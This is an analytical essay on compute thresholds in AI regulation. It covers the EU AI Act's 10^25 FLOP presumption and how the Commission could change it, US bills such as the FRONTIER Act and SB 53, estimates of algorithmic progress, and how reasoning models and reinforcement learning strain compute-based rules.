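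Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill for not letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold, and questions whether the office could do its job at all. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs it. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special pay for technical staff, whereas an earlier draft gave a comparable body $100 million a year for three years. Such an office might struggle to write its first regulations within the bill's 180-day deadline, let alone judge how much compute makes a model dangerous.

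The other complaint is that a regulator could move the thresholds to suppress open-source AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), describes an early analysis that conceded the bill would not do this as written but condemned it because "the regulator could move the thresholds". He replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government later learns about it. A simpler answer is that section 3(f) only lets the regulator raise the thresholds, which frees developers from duties. The complaint would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose agency could have lowered the compute figure, though the cost test would still have protected small developers.

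Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The reported changes do not concern the thresholds, but one could affect who controls the number, because the new version would override only less strict state laws. A state that lowered its own threshold might be able to keep it, whereas the July version would have prevented states from imposing new duties of this kind.

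### How the Commission would change 10^25

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament and Council. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review.

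Article 97 lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have named. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

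To block the act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority, which weights votes partly by population. Neither can rewrite the act. If Parliament would accept 5 × 10^25 but the Commission has chosen 10^26, Parliament must either accept the Commission's figure or block the act and keep the old one. Either institution can also withdraw the Commission's power.

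This gives the Commission control of the agenda. France and Germany can lobby for a higher number, but they cannot put one to a vote, and they would need many other governments to block the Commission's choice.

The procedure is fast for European lawmaking but slow compared with the pace of AI development. At fourfold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs increases by a factor of 1.4 during the three-month objection period, or doubles if Parliament or the Council extends that period to six months.

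### Down, to keep up with better algorithms

The best reason to lower a threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. If 10^25 FLOP marked a worrying level of ability in 2023, a developer with better methods can now reach that level with less. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to consider lowering the threshold. They add that a threshold below the frontier could make sense if society adapts too slowly to what AI models can do, or if more people become willing and able to misuse them.

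A lower threshold would cover many models that nobody worries about. At 10^24 FLOP, the European presumption of systemic risk would apply to Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. It would also apply to older models whose developers used a lot of compute inefficiently. The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues suggests that a regulator might have to exempt models built before a certain date, which would complicate a rule valued mainly for its simplicity. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only after other tools have failed.

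### Up, to spare small firms and harmless models

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year even if nobody changes it. Heim and Koessler warn that the duties will increasingly fall on developers who can't easily afford them, and that the regulator will have more and more models to supervise.

A model can also turn out to be safer than people feared. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about misuse. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far too small for any of today's thresholds, but the same could happen with larger models. Heim and Koessler argue that if models just above a threshold prove to pose little risk, regulators should raise it and concentrate on models that might pose more. Erben and colleagues add that a dangerous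 ability may become less dangerous as defenders get AI tools of their own.

Progress in algorithms makes a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also lets smaller companies build capable models, so a lower threshold would burden more of them.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to cover every model with a particular level of ability. To show what is coming, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. At fourfold annual growth, 10^25 in December 2023 becomes 6.4 × 10^26 three years later. Covering every model with a given ability requires a threshold that falls as that ability takes less compute to reach. If the compute needed halved every year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, the threshold would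 be 1.25 × 10^24 after the same three years. Officials who agreed on all the facts but had different purposes could therefore set thresholds that differ by a factor of about 500.

### Does the European category move with the frontier?

Heim and Koessler believe that the AI Act's category of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier. If they are right, the Act suggests that the threshold should rise. They argue that if lawmakers had meant the best models of a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named the date so that developers knew whether their models qualified. The Act's instruction to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art supports this reading.

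However, the Act treats systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so on the moving-frontier reading, a model can leave the systemic-risk category because someone else has built a better one. If the older model could help a novice make a pathogen last year, it still can, and more people may now be using it.

The Commission can deal with some such cases by designating individual models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This makes raising the number less risky in Europe than in the United States. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide no similar power, so their frontier duties would not apply at all to a model that falls below a raised threshold. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model applies only to models above the threshold.

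### The proposal for 10^26 and two reviews a year

In October 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that 10^25 would also catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for a regulator to hire staff sensibly.

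The figure of 10^26 is close to what the moving-frontier reading implies, since growth of fourfold a year for 22 months raises 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^26. But a single correction would soon have been out of date, because another 14 months of growth would have raised the equivalent threshold to about 5 × 10^26 by December 2026.

They therefore proposed that the regulator review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much more efficient algorithms had become. At each review, the regulator would have to plan for the two-fold growth expected before the next one, because a threshold aimed only at the current frontier would be too low within months.

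They compare three ways to organise the updates:

- A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known training run automatically, for example at a tenth of its size. Grok 4 would put it at about 5 × 10^25. But a leading company could move everyone's threshold by announcing a huge run or keeping one secret, and the formula ignores progress in algorithms.
- Reviews at fixed intervals would give experts and companies time to present evidence. Companies could also time their projects and announcements to suit the calendar.
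- Continuous assessment by a permanent expert body could respond to a sudden breakthrough. It would need more staff, and developers would have less warning of a change.

The study's summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews, while its detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment. The two are compatible, since a permanent office could monitor the field all year and publish its decisions every six months. It could also publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a developer planning a training run of two to six months would have some idea of which rules would apply when the run ended.

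Changing the number twice a year would be awkward under Article 97, which gives Parliament and the Council up to six months to consider a delegated act. If either used the full six months, the next review would be due before the first change had taken effect. Reviewing the number twice a year but amending it only every year or two would be more practical, provided the Commission set it high enough to last.

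The case for 10^26 rests more on the regulator's workload than on evidence of safety. Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk remains poorly understood, so they cannot show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 are harmless. They argue that a small office will do more good by examining 15 leading models closely than by processing paperwork for hundreds. This is reasonable if the office would otherwise be overwhelmed, but less persuasive if the Commission could hire more people.

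### An agency's number or a legislature's

An agency can change a number more quickly than a legislature and can employ people who understand what it means. But an administration that disliked SB 1047's approach could have raised a movable threshold to 10^30, leaving no models to regulate without repealing the law. An agency that could lower the number freely might also bring in companies that the legislature had deliberately left out. The FRONTIER Act prevents the second problem by allowing only increases, and its criteria offer some protection against the first, because a court could strike down an increase that exempted models known to be dangerous.

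Courts also limit how much of the decision a legislature can delegate. The US Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A statute that explicitly lets an agency set a number, and gives criteria for doing so, is therefore safer than one that leaves officials to interpret a vague term such as "advanced model". The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of a law. Article 51(3) plainly allows 10^25 to be changed to 10^26, but replacing compute with a different kind of threshold would be harder to defend.

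If only legislators can change the number, developers have more certainty, which matters when a training run costs $100 million. Elected politicians are also responsible for deciding whom the law covers. But if they leave the number alone, the law can expand to cover more models without a vote. A threshold of 10^26 applied to no known model in 2023 and to a handful by 2026.

SB 53 compromises by requiring expert advice but leaving the decision to politicians. The annual report should make it harder for California's legislature to overlook an outdated number, but it cannot make the legislature act. A bill to raise the threshold would look like a favour to AI companies, and they would oppose a bill to lower it.

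### The campaign to raise the European threshold

Pressure to change the threshold in Europe began before the duties took effect. In July 2025 the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Mistral, France's leading developer, had a direct interest, since Epoch AI estimates that training its Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the number and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Article 52(2) of the Act already lets developers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or stronger way to do so.

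Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have given French and German companies all they wanted. At most four of the models known by the summer of 2025 might have stayed above it, all from American companies. This explains why governments with local developers to protect and experts who wanted a better-targeted law could support the same change, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to raise the number because the state of the art has moved, but doesn't list helping European companies as a reason.

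The Commission planned to brief member states on a possible update in September 2025. It wanted to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. This was sensible, because it could change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the whole AI Act to negotiation.

By April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and that experts and governments had urged an update. He described the choice as a test of whether the Act could adapt to the market while remaining predictable for companies.

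In July 2026, the simplification effort produced the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, according to the National Law Review. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, published on 20 November 2026, still describes both the duties and the Commission's power to fine developers as in force.

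As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold or published a draft of one. Even if it adopted one that month, the objection period would normally run until March 2027. In the meantime, the developer of an unremarkable model above 10^25 FLOP can avoid the extra duties only by getting an exemption.

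## Do better algorithms let dangerous models slip under a fixed threshold?

A fixed threshold can also miss models that have become more dangerous. As training methods improve, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when it first appears may take less than 10^25 a year or two later. This has already happened at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where several models trained with less compute clearly outperform GPT-4, which used about twice the threshold. Whether the threshold has failed depends on whether it was meant to catch every dangerous model or only the first model with each new ability.

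### Hooker's argument

The best-known statement of the problem is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the link between compute and performance changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to stay meaningful.

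Better data is one reason, because a developer that removes duplicates and low-value text can train on fewer tokens without losing performance. Developers also improve models with techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, in which a small model imitates a large one. The largest changes come from new designs. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, changed how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute could be. Hooker expects another such change, which could make a threshold based on today's designs irrelevant.

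Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Over two years, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. She also points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

These comparisons use parameters, though, and the thresholds count compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

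- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The better model used about a fifth as much compute as the other. That is still a large saving for two models released about seven months apart, so the example supports Hooker's argument, but much less strongly than a comparison of parameter counts would.

Cohere repeated her argument for policymakers in its paper on the limits of thresholds, warning that more and more models well below a threshold would outperform models above it while facing less oversight, and that companies might deliberately use less compute to stay below. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from American chips already have strong reasons to economise on compute. For them, the threshold is probably a minor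 incentive compared with the price and scarcity of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

Hooker convincingly shows the direction of change, but a regulator also needs to know how fast the change is happening. It is a minor problem if a threshold loses its meaning over 20 years, but a serious one if that happens in two.

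### How fast the required compute falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the standard estimate. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three collections of text, recording how well each model predicted the text, how many parameters it had and how much data its developers used. They started from a scaling law:

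loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and token become more effective every year, and found the rates of improvement that best fit the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

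This estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the study, acknowledges that this assumption is false and that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

A second estimate uses broader tests of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They assumed that the score C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

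C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k gives the benefit of more compute, and b gives the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, the researchers looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year. The annual saving in compute is therefore:

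e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

The estimate depends heavily on the slope, k. It is 4 times a year with the slope from the Llama 2 family and 20 times a year with the slope from Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the researchers' range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how much less compute later developers need each year to reproduce an existing ability. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a level at every five points. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 57-fold in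 an average that gave more weight to levels with better data.

The individual lines are unreliable. The annual saving was twofold at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. The larger figure arose partly because Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. This happened because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week. But when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average annual saving fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

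| Source | What it measures | Annual fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores across many benchmarks | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI | The author's best guess for all training | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 times, around a best guess of 20 |

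The lower estimates have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, and that a study of prices for running models estimated threefold.

The speed of catching up matters most for a fixed threshold, because a regulator wants to know when someone below it can do what only large developers could do before. Catching up is easier than discovering something first, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on text written by the first model. Even so, Scher's figure is probably too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and more of them are reasoning models, which replace some training compute with inference compute. A catch-up rate of a factor of 6 to 20 a year seems reasonable, but a more precise estimate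 would not be very reliable.

### What three years of progress does to 10^26

Suppose an ability would have taken 10^26 FLOP to reach in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order. Dividing that figure by the annual rate three times, once for each year, gives the compute needed in October 2026. The costs use the rental prices assumed earlier.

| Annual fall | Compute needed in October 2026 (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
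|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | $140,000 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | $34,000 |
| 57 times | 5.4 × 10^20 | $760 |

Every row is below both the American and European thresholds. The compute needed for the ability would stay above 10^25 only near the slow end of the 2024 study's range, where a halving every 14 months gives 1.7 × 10^25.

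The last row is not believable, because it implies that someone could train a model well beyond GPT-4 for less than the price of a good laptop. The high rates come from a short period of rapid improvement in reasoning and in learning from other models, and Scher himself forecasts only one year ahead. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier, with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the original compute. One of his critics predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so it is difficult to say who was closer.

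The starting point is also hypothetical, because nobody trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 2023. Methods had improved by the time xAI released Grok 3 in 2025, so it was presumably better than a 2023 model trained with the same compute would have been.

### Capable models below 10^25

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published the necessary figures. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

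6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, on a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. Reaching the total above in that many chip-hours would require each chip to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. That utilisation is ordinary, so the two methods agree.

DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 3% of the American threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Llama scored 88.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% and Llama scored 51.1%. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI also lists above the EU threshold, scored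 49.9%.

So the European threshold covered the weaker models in this comparison but not the stronger one. Some of the gap reflects Meta's decision to build a conventional dense model. Critics see Llama 3.1 as an example of a developer using more compute to make up for weaker methods.

Two of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, used more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but also stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued with about 15 trillion more to make Kimi K2.5. Under the European Commission's guidelines, both stages belong to the same model, so the table gives their total. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens.

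| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 37 billion | not used | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |
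| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-4 scored 21.5, although OpenAI had used more than five times as much compute to train it. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is Epoch AI's estimate, which Scher used. The index favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023, but the 44-point gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

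GLM-5 compares well with Claude Opus 4, which may be above the American threshold. Z.ai reports that GLM-5 solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 nine months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times GLM-5's pre-training total. The companies ran their own tests, and newer models are more likely to have seen similar problems in training, so a small difference in scores means little, but the difference in compute is much larger than those errors.

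These totals count only pre-training. Under the EU's broader count, GLM-5 would cross 10^25 FLOP if later training and private synthetic data took another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half of its pre-training total. That is quite possible, but outsiders cannot check. DeepSeek-V3 is a safer example of a model below the threshold, because its total would have to triple to reach 10^25. All of these models exceed 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission's lighter test for general-purpose models still covers them.

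Savings also appear at much smaller scales. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025. OpenAI trained each with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates the implied improvement at two to five times a year. Scher cites a faster improvement at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model writes so much more before answering that it costs more to run.

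### Why the newest abilities still tend to appear in large runs

Defenders of thresholds reply that more efficient algorithms help every developer. If a new method doubles what each operation achieves, laboratories with 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP get the equivalent of 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26, and the larger one still has 100 times as much. Researchers call this adjusted quantity effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. At the frontier, both factors grow. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, while a developer whose actual compute stays constant gets only the threefold gain.

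Ho and colleagues' capability scores show how this works. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 a year, of which improvements in methods would supply about 0.3 even if nobody used more compute. A developer that kept training with GPT-4's budget for three years would therefore expect to reach:

1.60 + (3 × 0.3) = 2.5

That is the level of OpenAI's o3, which scores 2.51. The developer would get there around March 2026, about 11 months after OpenAI released o3. By then the frontier would be at about 3.25 if its trend had continued. In this example, models trained with a constant amount of compute become much more capable but still fall further behind the leaders. The rate of 0.3 is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but the lag would disappear only if methods explained nearly all progress.

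Large developers may also benefit more from the same discovery. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design most language models used before it. They trained small models of both kinds with increasing amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. Most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as different ways of marking the positions of words, gave about the same benefit at every size, and together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

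If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and small developers gained less than the averages suggest. But the researchers extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to runs about 100,000 times larger. They also relied on earlier studies for the effect of better data. Epoch AI suspects that data explains a large part of recent progress, since capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

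Defenders of a fixed threshold have a stronger argument about distillation, because somebody has to train the large model first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't by itself create higher ones. To the extent that low-compute models depend on distillation, a model with the same ability must first be trained with more compute, and that earlier model is more likely to be above the threshold.

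A threshold can therefore flag new abilities when they first appear, even if it fails to identify every dangerous model. Transformer's case for testing each new generation of models relies on flagging new abilities. Hooker shows that small models now do what large ones did earlier, which mainly weakens the case for using a threshold to identify all dangerous models. If the earlier large model crossed the threshold, its abilities were already flagged before smaller models gained them.

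### Where the first appearance falls

Even as an alarm, a threshold works only if the first model with a new ability was trained with more compute than the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP has a better record of meeting this condition than one of 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first widely available reasoning model. Epoch AI lists its training compute as above 10^25 FLOP. It was probably below 10^26 FLOP, because most leading models of the time used less than 6.3 × 10^25. The European threshold would have caught o1 if the duties had been in force, but the American one probably would not have.

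Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 the highest score in their list of notable models, at 2.65, ahead of 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI trained it with about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be almost exactly 10^26 FLOP. The most capable model of mid-2025 may therefore have missed the American threshold, while the slightly weaker Grok 4 exceeded it several times over. New abilities seem to appear in large runs at well-funded companies, but not necessarily in the very largest run, which supports a threshold some distance below the largest run.

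### How much warning the alarm gives

The time between the first appearance of an ability and its arrival below the threshold depends on how far above the line the first model was. If that model used C operations, the threshold is T and the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, then:

years of warning = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(r)

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, was five times the American threshold and 50 times the European one.

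| Annual fall | Time until the ability needs less than 10^26 | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 17 months |

Regulators get less warning when an ability first appears in a model trained with compute closer to the threshold. An ability that first took 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below 10^25 in about 12 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year, or 8 months if they improved sixteenfold. The interval can be even shorter. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to it. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, so the pre-training compute was a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

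By this formula, raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, as some experts have proposed, would shorten the warning. For an ability that first appears at 5 × 10^26, the warning would fall from 26 months to 11 if algorithms improve sixfold a year. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while the largest runs keep growing, the warning gets longer, but the threshold also covers many more harmless models.

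Evidence on open-weight models suggests that regulators should plan for the shorter intervals. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on its capability index. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, most of which are open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Benchmarks probably overstate the ability of trailing models, because their developers can tune them to existing tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

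A few months' warning is short but useful. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model above the threshold, it can warn the government, which would then have time to get software flaws fixed or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders before an open model has the same ability. But the warning has to arrive quickly. By the time a delegated act changing the European threshold took effect, an open model with the ability might already be available for download.

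The same lag comes close to disqualifying a fixed threshold as a way to catch every dangerous model. Within a year of an ability's first appearance, a developer may publish the weights of a model that has it but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, that developer would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model individually, and the three American states' frontier laws would not apply to the model at all. If the Commission designated it later, no one could recall the copies already downloaded. A malicious user could also download the weights for free instead of paying even the lower training prices in the table above.

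## Does the shift to reinforcement learning and inference compute weaken the threshold?

When governments set the thresholds in 2023, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training bigger ones on more text. Since OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, more of the improvement has come from using far more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and from letting the finished model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better at science and mathematics than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute.

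Reinforcement learning and inference compute cause different problems for a threshold. Reinforcement learning is training, so a law can count it, but each operation may add much more or much less capability than an operation of pre-training. Inference compute used after release doesn't count toward the total, so a model below the threshold can become far more capable when someone pays for longer answers.

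### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, according to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone.

Epoch AI's explanation is that the methods behind reasoning models made post-training, which had typically taken about 1% as much compute as pre-training, much more productive. A developer could now cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch AI illustrates this with approximate costs:

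- GPT-4.5: $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training.
- A model of equal performance with the new methods: $20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training.

At the rental prices assumed earlier, the first budget buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the second about 1.6 × 10^25. The first model would be above the American threshold and the second only just above the European one, even though they perform equally well. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. The second budget is also for matching GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was better and probably took several times as much.

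Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good practice problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

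GPT-4.5 does not show that pre-training had stopped working, although other ways of improving a model had become cheaper. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, worked out how benchmark scores rise with compute across eight Llama 3 models, then extended the trend to GPT-4.5. The model scored about as well as its compute predicted, or better.

OpenAI's overall use of compute grew even though GPT-5's total, the number relevant to a threshold, was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. Much of that went on experiments, which the European count mostly leaves out.

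In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that this would not last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. After that, a developer could not triple it without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good text or practice problems.

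The prediction looks correct. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained on 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days. If the chips were B200s at 40% utilisation, 90 days gives:

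100,000 × (2,250 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation may have been much lower, as it usually is in reinforcement learning. But even at 15%, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26. The total would fall below the 1.4 × 10^26 assumed for GPT-4.5 only if utilisation averaged under 8%. These are press figures, and OpenAI has not published a total.

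### Reinforcement learning's share of the total

Few developers say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The table's estimates for 2025 models come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, except the one for Grok 4, which is based on a chart xAI showed at the model's launch.

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10^19 | under 0.01% |
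| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | about 1.5 × 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | about 100% |

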